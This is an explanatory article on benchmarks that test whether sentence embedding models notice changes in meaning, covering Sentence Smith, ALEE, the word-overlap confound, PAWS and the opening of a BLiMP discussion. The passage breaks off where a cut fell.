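A simple rule can put "not" into a short sentence, but swapping the roles in a long one is harder because the rule would have to identify who does what to whom, then repair the word order, verb forms and pronouns. Sentence Smith, which Li and colleagues presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, avoids this by turning the sentence into a graph of its meaning, editing the graph and generating a new sentence from the result.

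*Examining Multilingual Embedding Models Cross-Lingually Through LLM-Generated Adversarial Examples* (Michail, Clematide and Sennrich, 2025) uses a large language model to write the foils instead. Li and colleagues object that this costs more and gives the tester less control over what changes. Their method needs only small neural networks and can produce new test items at any time, so a model can't have seen them in training.

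### From a sentence to a graph and back

The graphs follow Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a standard that records the concepts in a sentence and the relations between them. In the usual notation, the graph for "The snake bites the tiger" is:

```
(b / bite-01
   :ARG0 (s / snake)
   :ARG1 (t / tiger))
```

The letters b, s and t name the nodes of the graph. ARG0 is the biter and ARG1 is the bitten. The number in "bite-01" picks out one sense of the verb and specifies which arguments go with it, as Hoang, Yang and Wein (2025) explain in *The Role of PropBank Sense IDs*. The same graph can be written as five facts:

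- b is an instance of bite-01
- s is an instance of snake
- t is an instance of tiger
- the ARG0 of b is s
- the ARG1 of b is t

Sentence Smith makes a foil in four steps:

1. **Parse.** A model built on BART, a fairly small language model, turns the sentence into a graph.
2. **Edit.** A rule changes the graph. To swap the roles, it exchanges s and t, so that the ARG0 of b is now the tiger and the ARG1 is the snake.
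3. **Generate.** Another BART model writes a sentence from the new graph: "The tiger bites the snake."
4. **Filter.** An NLI model compares the new sentence with the original, and the program discards the foil if the meaning hasn't changed in the required way.

With p for the parser, g for the generator and t₁ to tₙ for the edits, the first three steps are

s′ = g(tₙ(… t₁(p(s)) …))

where s is the original sentence and s′ the new one. The formula allows several edits in a row. Deleting the tiger and then negating the verb gives "The snake doesn't bite."

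To test an embedding model, Li and colleagues also need a paraphrase, here "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent". They measure how much wording two sentences share by comparing their sets of distinct words:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Word overlap is the number of words that occur in both sentences divided by the number that occur in at least one. The original has four distinct words (the, snake, bites, tiger) and the paraphrase has seven (a, tiger, is, being, bitten, by, serpent). They share only "tiger", so their overlap is 1/10. The foil has the same four words as the original, so its overlap is 4/4, or 1. A model that mostly compares words will choose the foil.

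Comparing the graphs gives the opposite result. AMR doesn't distinguish active from passive sentences, so a correct graph of the paraphrase differs from the original's only in having "serpent" instead of "snake". The paraphrase therefore shares four of the five facts with the original, while the foil shares only three because both roles have changed.

### The five edits

Sentence Smith has five edits, shown here on the snake and the tiger:

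| Edit | Change to the graph | Possible foil |
|---|---|---|
| Polarity negation | Add a negative polarity mark to a node | The snake does not bite the tiger. |
| Role swap | Exchange two nodes | The tiger bites the snake. |
| Underspecification | Remove a node at the edge of the graph | The snake bites. |
| Antonym replacement | Replace a concept with its opposite | The small snake bites the tiger. (from "The big snake …") |
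| Hypernym substitution | Replace a concept with a broader one | The animal bites the tiger. |

The program picks the nodes at random but skips pronouns in the negation, antonym and hypernym edits. The opposites and broader terms come from WordNet, a dictionary that records such relations between words.

The name of an edit does not always describe what the resulting foil tests. A "role swap" can exchange any two nodes, whether or not they are an agent and a patient. From a sentence about Jean-Marc Wenger, who lives in Klingau and found some gold, it produced "Jean-Marc Klonau a Wenger resident found gold", which swaps his surname with the name of his town. Underspecification can remove a negation. It changed "The reason for the crash is not known" to "The reason for the crash was known", so this pair tests negation.

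That last foil also moved from the present to the past. AMR records little about tense, so the generator has to guess it. Another foil was meant only to change "near" to "far", but it also turned several carcasses into one and some watering holes into one water hole. The generator also misspells names, as with "Klonau". A model may therefore reject a foil because of an unintended change.

AMR also poorly represents scope, the part of a sentence that a word such as "all" or "not" applies to. This makes quantifiers awkward to test with AMR, and none of the five edits targets them.

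### What the filter keeps

Someone generating paraphrases would use the NLI labels to discard contradictions, while someone generating foils has to discard sentences that mean the same as the original. For their main test, Li and colleagues went further and kept a foil only if the NLI model was more than 90% confident that it contradicted the original.

They show the effect on "I'm happy that things are going so well":

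| Edit | New sentence | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | I'm happy things aren't going so well for me | Kept |
| Role swap | So happy things are going so well for me | Dropped |
| Underspecification | Happy things are going so well | Dropped (96.2% entailment) |
| Antonym | I'm happy things are stopping so well | Kept |
| Hypernym | I'm happy the attributes are going so well | Dropped (neutral) |

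The filter was useful for the underspecified sentence, which someone could easily read as an informal version of the original. But requiring a contradiction is a strange way to test hypernyms, because an ordinary hypernym foil, such as "The animal bites the tiger", follows from the original sentence. A correct NLI model will label it an entailment, and the filter will discard it.

The hypernym foils that survive must be unusual. The original may contain a negation, which reverses the inference. Li and colleagues give the example of "Penguins can't fly", which doesn't entail "Birds can't fly". Or WordNet's broader term may fit the context badly. In one foil that passed, an auction house "gave up" a gun belt it had sold. Or the generator may have changed something else. Only 8% of the foils in the larger dataset are hypernym substitutions, and they are poor evidence of how a model treats "snake"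 and "animal".

Underspecification has the same problem, since a sentence usually entails a version of itself with less detail. Li and colleagues print two such foils. One leaves out the word "not", and the other leaves out the name of a woman called Willis and refers to her as a man. Role swaps are less clear, because "The tiger bites the snake" contradicts "The snake bites the tiger" only if both sentences describe the same bite. Otherwise, the animals could be biting each other. Many NLI datasets are labelled on the assumption that both sentences describe the same event, but the filter may not apply it consistently.

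### The data

Li and colleagues applied the edits to the true paraphrases from PAWS and to a more varied set written by ChatGPT, which they call GPTP. After filtering, each item was a triplet of a sentence, its paraphrase and a foil.

| | PAWS | GPTP |
|---|---|---|
| Triplets | 1,737 | 11,456 |
| Average word overlap of sentence and paraphrase | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Negation | 39.5% | 36.5% |
| Antonym | 27.2% | 30.4% |
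| Role swap | 18.5% | 15.3% |
| Underspecification | 9.7% | 9.6% |
| Hypernym | 5.0% | 8.2% |

Negation and antonyms make up two thirds of both datasets, so a total score depends mainly on those two. Ordinary benchmarks have the same weighting problem, but here the labels let a tester recalculate the total with equal weights.

Two annotators checked 100 foils from each dataset and judged that the meaning had changed in 98% to 100% of them, so the expected answers are almost always right. They weren't asked whether the meaning had changed only in the intended way, so a role swap that also misspelled a name would pass this check. The annotators also found 34% to 45% of the foils less fluent than the original sentences. Awkward wording might make a foil easier for a model to reject, but it could also make it harder.

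### Triplet accuracy

The main measure is triplet accuracy, the share of triplets in which the model rates the paraphrase as more similar to the original than the foil is:

TACC = (1/n) Σ I[sim(s, p) > sim(s, f)]

Here n is the number of triplets, sim is usually cosine similarity, and I is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. Guessing gives a score of 50%. Zhu and colleagues used the same comparison for their triplets in 2018.

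Triplet accuracy only compares scores within a triplet, so Li and colleagues also calculate AUROC, the probability that a random paraphrase pair from anywhere in the data scores higher than a random foil pair. Suppose a model gives one triplet 0.9 for the paraphrase and 0.8 for the foil, and another triplet 0.6 and 0.5. Its triplet accuracy is 100%. But the paraphrase at 0.6 scores below the foil at 0.8, so only three of the four paraphrase-foil comparisons are correct and the AUROC is 0.75. The AUROC matters to anyone who wants to use a fixed threshold, for example to treat every pair above 0.7 as duplicates.

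Li and colleagues rank models overall by the harmonic mean of the two measures, which stays close to the lower one. They describe the final average over the two datasets as arithmetic, but the published figures are harmonic means, which give more weight to GPTP, the dataset where models do worse.

### How 29 models did

Here are eight of the 29 embedding models, with triplet accuracy in per cent. The last two columns give each model's rank among the 29 on Sentence Smith and MTEB.

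| Model | PAWS | GPTP | Rank here | Rank on MTEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-t5-large | 95.5 | 82.0 | 1 | 16 |
| ember-v1 | 96.0 | 76.0 | 2 | 5 |
| FAB-Ramy-v1 | 93.0 | 70.9 | 6 | 28 |
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 91.1 | 70.4 | 7 | 2 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 91.3 | 70.5 | 8 | 15 |
| LaBSE | 97.3 | 55.3 | 16 | 24 |
| cde-small-v1 | 88.4 | 57.2 | 19 | 1 |
| komninos | 91.4 | 32.6 | 29 | 25 |

LaBSE scores highest of the 29 models on PAWS but does little better than guessing on GPTP, although the edits are the same in both. A triplet score depends on the paraphrase as much as on the foil. When the paraphrase shares 90% of its words with the original, even a model that mainly compares words can rank it above the foil.

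Komninos, in the last row, simply averages word vectors, yet it gets 91% of the PAWS triplets right. Many foils there contain an extra "not", a new word or a misspelled name, and counting shared words is often enough to spot them. High scores on PAWS are therefore weak evidence that a model understands negation or roles. GPTP is the better test because the same reliance on shared words gives Komninos the wrong answer two times out of three. However, GPTP may underrate models that detect the change in meaning but give more weight to the change in wording.

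In the GPTP results, role swaps were the hardest edit on average and hypernyms the easiest, but Li and colleagues say the differences were not pronounced. The hypernym result should also be treated with caution because of how the filter affects hypernyms. Scores varied more between models than between edits. Sentence-t5-large did well on every edit, and all-mpnet-base-v2 was the most consistent across them. Many models handled negation moderately well, but some got 40% or less of the negation triplets right.

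Li and colleagues also tested two much larger models on GPTP, both built on language models with about 7 billion parameters. The one based on Mistral scored 41.6% and the one based on Qwen scored 54.0%, far behind sentence-t5-large. Both did worst on negation, where they got more than half of the answers wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that training for search and long texts made these models less sensitive to small differences in meaning, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

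### Does the ranking depend on the filter?

Because the strict filter selects a particular kind of foil, Li and colleagues built a second version of GPTP from foils it had rejected, using those that the NLI model gave a 50% to 80% probability of being neutral. In the example about things going well, only the role swap would qualify.

The new foils were harder for the leading models. Sentence-t5-large fell from 82.0% to 72.6% but still came first. Some models changed rank considerably, such as Paraphrase-MiniLM, which dropped from 11th to 18th. But the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.91, so the choice between confident contradictions and doubtful neutral cases made little difference overall to which models did well.

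This is reassuring about the ranking of models but not about the results for each edit, because the published comparison gives only total scores. It also doesn't help with hypernyms, because both versions lack foils that clearly follow from the original, such as "The animal bites the tiger".

### Comparison with MTEB

The correlation between the Sentence Smith and MTEB rankings was much lower, at 0.54. Models that do well on one tend to do well on the other, with large exceptions. In October 2024, cde-small-v1 was the best model on MTEB with fewer than 400 million parameters. It rejects only 57% of the GPTP foils, while sentence-t5-large, which ranked sixteenth on MTEB among these models, rejects 82%.

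The models sentence-t5-large, FAB-Ramy-v1 and cde-small-v1 account for just over half of the disagreement between the rankings, measured by squared differences in rank. Most of the other models ranked fairly close to their MTEB position.

A good search model may reasonably place a sentence close to its negation, so the 0.54 doesn't prove that MTEB fails to measure what it sets out to measure. Li and colleagues warn against treating their ranking as a measure of general quality. It applies to using cosine similarity to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, a narrower purpose than most embedding models have.

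### ALEE

AMR parsers work best in English and barely exist for most languages. Michail, Opitz and Clematide, who had worked on Sentence Smith, addressed this with new colleagues in ALEE, published in July 2026. ALEE still edits the graphs in English, but the sentence that the model has to match is a translation.

For example, the English sentence "The doctor believes the treatment works" has a translation in Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh spoken in Switzerland. The program negates the English verb, which gives "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works". The model passes if

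sim(translation, original) > sim(translation, foil)

Nobody has to edit or label anything in Sursilvan. Michail and colleagues only needed collections of texts with existing translations, and they used three:

| | FLORES-200 | WMT24++ | BOUQuET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 200 | 61 | 275 |
| English texts | 1,012 | 818 | 1,052 |
| Negation foils | 558 | 668 | 669 |
| Role-swap foils | 334 | 377 | 333 |
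| Antonym foils | 484 | 609 | 597 |
| Hypernym foils | 216 | 354 | 341 |

Michail and colleagues dropped underspecification and limited role swaps to agents and patients. They also replaced the strict filter with a looser one that runs the NLI model in both directions. The new filter rejects a foil if each sentence entails the other, or if the probability of entailment exceeds 80% in either direction. Neutral foils can now pass, but the filter still excludes the plainest hypernym foils because the model confidently classifies them as entailments. They acknowledge the conflict and say the rule worked best in practice for keeping out foils whose meaning hadn't changed.

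Michail and colleagues checked 200 foils from each collection by hand and judged 99% to 100% valid and 96% to 98% grammatical. Grammatical foils can still be absurd. For example, a sentence about a team looking for an effect of tidal forces became one about "effects that the tide looks at". The researchers argue that such a foil is still a valid test because the meaning has changed. But a model might reject it for being odd, without identifying who was looking for what.

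The best models were Multilingual E5-large-instruct, which led on FLORES-200 and BOUQuET, and LaBSE, which led on WMT24++. LaBSE was trained to match sentences with their translations and reject close but wrong matches. ALEE is almost the same task, which may be why LaBSE does so much better on it than on GPTP.

The models also received different instructions. E5-instruct was prompted to "Represent every detail of this text to avoid matching to hard negatives", which nearly describes the test. It scored 84% on BOUQuET, compared with 79% for the ordinary E5-large model, and the prompt may account for some of that gap. The Qwen3 embedding models received the same instruction and still did worse than several smaller models. Within the Qwen3 family, however, the average rose from 69% for the smallest model to 80% for the largest.

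#### Longer texts

ALEE can also test paragraphs. The program splits a paragraph into sentences and edits the first one. It runs the NLI check on the edited sentence and then on the whole paragraph. If either check shows that the meaning hasn't changed, the program undoes the edit and tries the next sentence. The foil differs from the original paragraph in only one sentence.

Accuracy fell as texts got longer. On WMT24++, it was 9.4% lower for texts of several sentences than for single sentences, and 15.4% lower for paragraphs. On BOUQuET, it was 16.0% lower for paragraphs than for sentences.

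This is roughly what we should expect from embeddings of a fixed size. A paragraph and its foil have nearly everything in common, so their embeddings are likely to be very close, and small accidental differences can decide which is nearer to the translation. Longer texts may also be harder to match for other reasons, such as looser translations. Either way, a model's accuracy on single sentences will probably overstate how well it notices one changed sentence in a paragraph, which matters for search engines that store whole paragraphs.

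#### Languages with little training data

Each collection uses the same English originals and foils for every language. This makes comparisons between languages unusually fair, because the edits can't be harder in one language than in another.

Accuracy tended to be higher for languages with more text online. Its Spearman correlation with the amount of text per language in CC-100, a collection of web text, was 0.77 on FLORES-200 and 0.73 on BOUQuET. CC-100 is a rough stand-in for each model's training data, but five of the 14 smaller models build on a model trained on it.

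For one model, GTE Multilingual, the developers published the amounts of data per language at two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to fill in missing words. In fine-tuning, it learns from pairs of texts that belong together. The correlations with accuracy were:

| | FLORES-200 | WMT24++ | BOUQuET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Fine-tuning data | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

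Fine-tuning data was the better predictor each time. It may be the more important of the two, since it teaches the model which texts should have similar embeddings. But languages with plenty of one kind of data usually have plenty of the other, so correlations from a single model can't separate their effects.

Models also did worse in languages whose words they split into many small pieces. Among the six written varieties of Romansh, the correlation between the number of pieces and accuracy was −0.99. But six data points are very few, and the varieties with fewer speakers also have less text for models to learn from, so splitting may result from scarce data as much as it causes errors.

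A low score in a rare language therefore says little about negation or semantic roles. The model may simply not understand the sentence. Comparisons between edits in the same languages are more informative about the phenomena, and here ALEE gives a different picture from Sentence Smith. These are the average accuracies of the 17 models, in per cent:

| | Negation | Role swap | Antonym | Hypernym |
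|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES-200 | 84 | 79 | 80 | 79 |
| WMT24++ | 84 | 81 | 83 | 83 |
| BOUQuET | 77 | 71 | 70 | 71 |

Negation is the easiest edit in all three ALEE collections, though only by about a point on WMT24++, whereas hypernyms were the easiest on average in Sentence Smith. The results differ most for the largest models. The two 7-billion-parameter models in Sentence Smith did worse on negation than on any other edit and got most of those triplets wrong. In ALEE, Qwen3-Embedding-8B does better on negation than on any other edit, getting 78% to 88% of triplets right. But LaBSE and Nomic's embedding model do better on hypernyms than on negation in all three collections.

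## When a controlled test has a confound of its own

Negating a sentence usually keeps its words and adds one more, while paraphrasing it replaces most of them. A test that compares a closely worded foil, such as a negation, with a distant paraphrase therefore varies meaning and wording together. Wording is then a confound, because it could explain the result instead of meaning.

Frias measured this difference in short instructions, using the same word-overlap formula as Sentence Smith. A typical reversal had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original instruction, while a full restatement had about 0.06. Frias argues that natural examples tend to follow this pattern whoever writes them, because languages mostly express denial by adding something to a positive sentence.

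### Scores below guessing

Suppose a test includes the instruction "Lock the back door before you leave the shop", with these two alternatives:

- **Paraphrase**: "Make sure the rear entrance is secured when you go home."
- **Foil**: "Never lock the back door before you leave the shop."

The paraphrase shares only "the" and "you" with the original, so its overlap is 2/17, or 0.12. The foil has all eight of the original's distinct words plus "never", for an overlap of 8/9, or 0.89. A program that only counts shared words will choose the foil. If all the other items follow the same pattern, its triplet accuracy and AUROC will both be 0.

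A program that picks the sentence with the most shared words would score 0% on this test, while guessing would give 50%. The program uses only word overlap and has no information about meaning, and in every item the wrong sentence shares more words. A program that picked the sentence with the fewest shared words would score 100%, also without any information about meaning.

A model that does notice the change in meaning can also score 0. Imagine one whose similarity score is the word overlap plus 0.3 if the meaning is the same. It gives the paraphrase 0.12 + 0.3 = 0.42 and the foil 0.89, so it chooses the foil. More generally, if a model gives weight α to word overlap and adds β for the same meaning, it chooses the paraphrase only if

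β > α · (overlap of foil − overlap of paraphrase)

Real models are more complicated than this formula, but it shows why the test can't distinguish a model with no sensitivity to meaning (β = 0) from one that is sensitive to meaning but even more sensitive to wording.

### Four cells

The remedy is a two-by-two design that crosses same or opposite meaning with high or low overlap. Here are all four cells for the same instruction, with each sentence's overlap in brackets:

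| | High overlap | Low overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Please lock the back door before you leave the shop. (0.89) | Make sure the rear entrance is secured when you go home. (0.12) |
| Opposite meaning | Never lock the back door before you leave the shop. (0.89) | Make sure the rear entrance is unlocked when you go home. (0.12) |

The naive test compares the top right cell with the bottom left. A balanced test compares the two sentences in each column, where the overlap is the same. The program that counts shared words ties in both columns, which gives it an AUROC of 0.5. The imaginary model scores 1.19 against 0.89 in the first column and 0.42 against 0.12 in the second, so it is right both times.

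The two sentences in each row have the same meaning, so any difference between their scores reflects the wording. If a model showed no such difference, a tester might suspect that the test wasn't working.

Frias first wrote the pairs by hand, but they failed a check. Among pairs that were supposed to have equal overlap, the average overlap was 0.72 for one kind of meaning and 0.52 for the other. Frias then generated new pairs, matching the overlap separately for each original sentence and without running any embedding model, and these passed the check.

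### The audit of embedding models

The final collection has 80 pairs, built from 10 original sentences for each of two tasks. One task is to judge whether two hypotheses are equivalent, and the other is to judge whether a rewritten instruction keeps the original's constraint. Frias tested seven embedding models, two of them in two configurations, which gave 18 results.

| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
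| Distant paraphrases against close opposites (naive) | exactly 0 in 13 of 18 results, at most 0.04 in the others |
| Same against opposite meaning, overlap balanced | 0.44 to 0.815 |
| High against low overlap, meaning held constant | 0.975 to 1 |

The models and original sentences are the same in all three rows, so the near-perfect inversion in the first row comes from the way the test pairs the sentences. In the last row, cosine similarity followed the wording very closely. The figure is that high partly because Frias set high and low overlap far apart, and it fell to between 0.62 and 0.93 when the difference was small.

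The balanced row also shows differences between models that the naive test had hidden. When Frias compared only complete reversals and paraphrases with equally high overlap, the two best encoders, BGE and mxbai, scored 0.90 and 0.895 on one task and 0.79 and 0.82 on the other. A shortened version of Nomic's embedding model scored only 0.535 and 0.44 on the same tasks, about what guessing would give.

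The same confound had misled Frias earlier in the project. In all 180 comparisons, restating a sentence had moved its embedding 2.6 to 10.3 times as far as reversing it, which seemed like strong evidence that reversal barely affects embeddings. But the reversals had high overlap and the restatements had low overlap, as a review later pointed out. With overlap held constant, reversals moved the embedding more than paraphrases did in 29 of 36 comparisons.

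Keeping a naive test and correcting for word overlap afterwards can work on one collection of texts and fail on another. Frias tried something similar by fitting a formula that combined cosine similarity with word overlap. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the formula scored 0.75 on one collection of rewritten instructions but 0.533 on another from a separate writing session. The correction didn't carry over because faithful rewrites had overlaps of 0.11 to 0.50 in the first collection and 0.06 to 0.79 in the second.

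The study is small. Each cell has 10 pairs per task, one annotator supplied the labels, and Frias is the only author. A single language model generated the texts, which are all short instructions or statements in a similar style. The gap between 0 and even the lowest balanced score is far too large to come from sampling error, but the ranking of the models could. The 95% interval for BGE's 0.90 runs from 0.73 to 1.

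Frias also audited a deployed system whose check for changes of meaning missed all 56 altered instructions. The check flagged only pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.60, and every altered pair scored above 0.83.

That result is a reason not to dismiss the naive comparison altogether. Real reversals often keep most of the original wording, while real restatements often change it. Pairs like those are the right test of whether a fixed cosine threshold will catch a reversed instruction, and a score near 0 would be a correct warning. Even a good encoder has trouble here, because the best threshold for high-overlap pairs typically differed from the best one for low-overlap pairs by about 0.26. But a naive test can't show that the embeddings contain no information about negation.

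### Holding overlap constant

Earlier work had dealt with parts of this problem. Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a standard paraphrase dataset, contains about 1,000 pairs with exactly the same words, 80% of which are paraphrases. A model can therefore do well by treating shared words as a sign of shared meaning. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, collected pairs for which this fails, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York".

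They made most of the non-paraphrases by swapping words or names of the same type, and kept a new sentence only if a language model rated it nearly as probable as the original. Five people then judged whether each pair meant the same, and the researchers used only pairs on which at least four agreed. These are the accuracies of two models on ordinary QQP pairs and on PAWS-QQP, the part of the dataset built from Quora questions:

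| Model | QQP | PAWS-QQP | PAWS-QQP, after training on PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 |

Paraphrases make up 31.3% of PAWS-QQP, so a program that always answered "paraphrase" would score about 31%. BERT scored 33.5%, so it probably gave that answer nearly every time. Unlike the bag-of-words model, BERT could improve with extra training, which didn't reduce its accuracy on ordinary questions.

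PAWS contains both paraphrases and non-paraphrases with high word overlap, so it covers two of the four cells in the two-by-two design, as HANS does for NLI. Frias credits it with only one. PAWS lacks the low-overlap pairs. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) addresses part of that gap by seeking paraphrases that share as few words as possible.

Word overlap can also make a model look better than it is. Yu and Ettinger (2020), in *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, compared human similarity ratings of two-word phrases with the cosine similarities from BERT and four similar models. The two agreed well on the full set of 3,345 pairs. The researchers then kept only the 410 pairs that contain the same two words in reverse order. People gave "law school" and "school law" a similarity of 0.38 out of 1, and "adult female"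 and "female adult" 0.81. Because both phrases in each of these pairs use the same words, overlap can't help a model predict which pairs people find more similar. The correlations often fell to about zero, and the best was below 0.3 even when the phrases appeared inside sentences.

Yu and Ettinger also trained classifiers to recognise paraphrases from the models' embeddings. The classifiers did very well when the wrong pairs were random phrases. When every pair shared exactly half its words, accuracy fell to just above the 50% expected from guessing, with a best result of about 60%. Word overlap may not account for the whole drop. "Data infrastructure" is closer to "communication infrastructure" in topic as well as wording than a random phrase would be, so it is harder to reject as a paraphrase. None of the five models was trained specifically to produce embeddings for comparison, so the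 results may not apply to models that were.

In these phrase tests, high word overlap usually pointed to the right answer, but in the naive negation test it pointed to the wrong one. Relying on word overlap can therefore produce a very good score or a score of zero, depending on which pairs the test uses.

#### A cue left in PAWS

Training on PAWS seemed a promising way to make models attend to more than words. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers* (2021), Yu and Ettinger trained the same five models on PAWS-QQP. The models reached 80% to 91% on PAWS-QQP itself, but this mostly failed to help them on the controlled phrase tests. The researchers suspected that PAWS-QQP had a shortcut of its own, the distance between the swapped words:

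relative distance = (positions the first swapped word moved) / (words in the longer sentence)

In "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?", the word "bad" moves from third place to sixth, so the relative distance is 3/6, or 0.5. Pairs tended to be paraphrases when the swap was short, but not when it was long. A simple classifier given only this distance got 71.3% of the test pairs right.

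The distance does help predict the label, but 68.7% of PAWS-QQP pairs aren't paraphrases, so a program that always answered "no" would do almost as well as 71.3% if the test pairs have about the same mix. The shortcut can't explain an accuracy of 91% by itself. But Yu and Ettinger point out that they measured only one swap per pair, so a model could get more from the full pattern of swaps than their classifier did.

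#### Matching the edits

Another approach is to match the edits instead of the sentences. Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, insert one word at a random place in a sentence, either "not", which should change the meaning, or an article such as "the", which shouldn't change it much. Both versions gain one word and keep all the others, so a good model should react more strongly to "not". The researchers plot the cosines for each kind of edit as a curve and measure how much the two curves overlap, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap).

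On short Dutch descriptions of job skills, the Dutch model GroNLP scored 0.02 and LaBSE scored 0.20. TF-IDF, a baseline that counts words and gives rarer ones more weight, scored 0.30 and separated the curves better than the other four models did. TF-IDF doesn't represent what a negation applies to, so it presumably separated them because the Dutch words for "not" and "the" differ in how often they occur. Matching the number of inserted words therefore doesn't control for their frequency.

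The measure also ignores direction. As Keuren and colleagues acknowledge, a model that reacted strongly to "the" and hardly at all to "not" could get a perfect 0. It is therefore important to look at the curves as well as the score.

### Why negation may look easier in ALEE

The overlap confound may explain why large embedding models did badly on negation in Sentence Smith but well on it in ALEE.

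In Sentence Smith, the foil overlaps with the original sentence much more than the paraphrase does on GPTP, where the paraphrases are loosely worded, but only slightly more, if at all, on PAWS. All 29 models that Li and colleagues ranked did better on PAWS, by 14 to 59 points. The two datasets also contain different texts, but the confound would be expected to produce a gap in the same direction for every model.

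ALEE starts from a translation instead. The Sursilvan sentence about the doctor shares no words with either English version, so both have an overlap of 0. In other languages, a translation may share names and numbers with the English, but the original and the foil usually contain the same ones. This nearly removes the foil's advantage in overlap, and in the simple formula above, any β greater than 0 gives the right answer.

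This would explain why large models do so much better on negation in ALEE. It doesn't fully explain why negation is easier than the other edits, because a role swap also keeps nearly all the words and should benefit just as much from a translation. Perhaps "not" adds something to the embedding, which the foil's high overlap outweighed in Sentence Smith, while a role swap only rearranges what was already there.

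All of this is an inference from comparing the two designs, not a finding of either study, and there are at least two other explanations.

Of the 29 ranked models, only LaBSE also appears in ALEE. It did much better there than on GPTP, as the overlap explanation predicts, but its training closely resembles the ALEE task, which could also explain the difference. Negation wasn't its easiest edit in ALEE, so the one model the studies share supports a general effect of overlap better than a special effect for negation.

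Sentence Smith's strict filter removes most of the milder role swaps and hypernyms, and the ones that remain may be unusually easy to reject. ALEE's looser filter keeps more of the mild ones, so negation could look easier only because the other edits are harder. But this wouldn't explain why the large models' accuracy on negation itself is so much higher.

A fairly cheap experiment could help decide between these explanations, using the existing Sentence Smith triplets. Instead of starting from the original, a tester could start from the paraphrase and ask which of the other two sentences is closer to it:

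sim(paraphrase, original) > sim(paraphrase, foil)

This is ALEE's comparison with an English paraphrase in place of the translation. If the paraphrase is "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent", then "The snake bites the tiger" and "The tiger bites the snake" each share one of ten distinct words with it, so neither has an advantage from word overlap. A negated foil shares one of twelve, which is nearly the same.

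If the large models' accuracy on negation rose well above 50% in this comparison, the wording would be the likely cause, because the models, foils and filter would be unchanged. If accuracy stayed below 50%, that would count against the overlap explanation. Testing the filters requires a separate comparison that applies each one to the same generated set of foils and checks whether negation's rank among the edits changes. Running ALEE's multilingual models on both the English and translated versions would show how much the results depend on the choice of model.

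### Unnatural foils

Matching the overlap doesn't help if a model can identify the foil by its oddness, as may be true of some awkward or absurd foils in Sentence Smith and ALEE. Michail and colleagues suggest that less natural foils can also test how robust a model is to unusual input. That is reasonable to test, but it is different from testing semantic roles.

ALEE has this problem even where the foils make sense, because it compares a human-written sentence with a machine-generated one. The original comes from the collection of translated texts, while the foil has passed through a parser and a generator. If either step loses a detail, the translation may match the original better than the foil for reasons unrelated to the edit. In the FLORES-200 collection, the median original has 24 tokens and the median foil has 20. This may be partly because shorter sentences are easier to edit successfully,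 but lost detail could also contribute.

High overlap makes a test too hard for a model that relies on words, but an odd foil makes it too easy. If a test has both flaws, their effects could partly cancel out and produce a plausible accuracy that hides them.

Keuren and colleagues' random insertions have a different version of the problem. "Lock the back not door" and "Lock the back the door" are both ungrammatical, so ungrammaticality alone doesn't identify the negation. But broken grammar may affect a model much more than meaning does. In short sentences, either kind of insertion drastically changed the embeddings from two of the models, leaving little difference between the effects of "not" and "the".

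Zhang and colleagues took more care over this in PAWS. Only about 3% of the candidate sentences passed the automatic checks on word swaps, and people then corrected or rejected those without seeing the originals. But the way a pair was made still predicts its label. In the Wikipedia part of PAWS, 88% of the word swaps changed the meaning, while 95% of the pairs made by translating a sentence into German and back kept it, so a model that could recognise the style of machine translation would have a useful clue. The researchers reduced this risk by also pairing swapped sentences with back-translated ones. Their bag-of-words model scored 55.8% on the resulting data, the same as always answering "not a paraphrase", so word counts alone were no help.

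Two controls would show how much an unnatural foil affects scores. A tester could pass the original through the same parser and generator without editing its graph, so that both options were machine-generated. Or a language model could pick the more natural option without seeing the sentence the options are supposed to match, much as the hypothesis-only classifiers labeled NLI examples without seeing the premise. If it picked the correct option more than 50% of the time, some of the items could be answered from naturalness alone.

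## Language models tested one phenomenon at a time

A language model gives every sentence a probability, so a tester can compare the probabilities of two sentences directly instead of measuring how close each sentence is to a third. This avoids the overlap confound in the naive negation tests, although sentence length and word frequency can still skew the comparison.

### Minimal pairs and probabilities

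Alex Warstadt and colleagues published BLiMP (the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs) in 2020. It covers 12 grammatical phenomena in English, split into 67 paradigms, each a set of sentence pairs that follow one template. One sentence in each pair is grammatical and the other isn't. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

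The model works from left to right and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. The product of these is the probability of the sentence. Testers usually add logarithms instead, which gives the same ranking:

log p(sentence) = Σ log p(wordᵢ | earlier words)

Here is one pair with invented values:

| Sentence | The | snakes | hurt | pronoun | full stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
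| The snakes hurt themselves. | −2.0 | −7.5 | −6.0 | −2.3 | −0.7 | −18.5 |
| The snakes hurt itself. | −2.0 | −7.5 | −6.0 | −5.8 | −0.9 | −22.2 |

The model passes because −18.5 is higher than −22.2. With natural logarithms, the difference of 3.7 means the first sentence is about 40 times as probable as the second. The first three words add the same amount to both totals, so they don't affect the difference. Either total alone is a poor measure of grammaticality, since a long grammatical sentence with many rare words can be less probable than a short ungrammatical one.

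Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, compare overall BLiMP scores with scores on single paradigms. Two of the hardest paradigms contain pairs like these:

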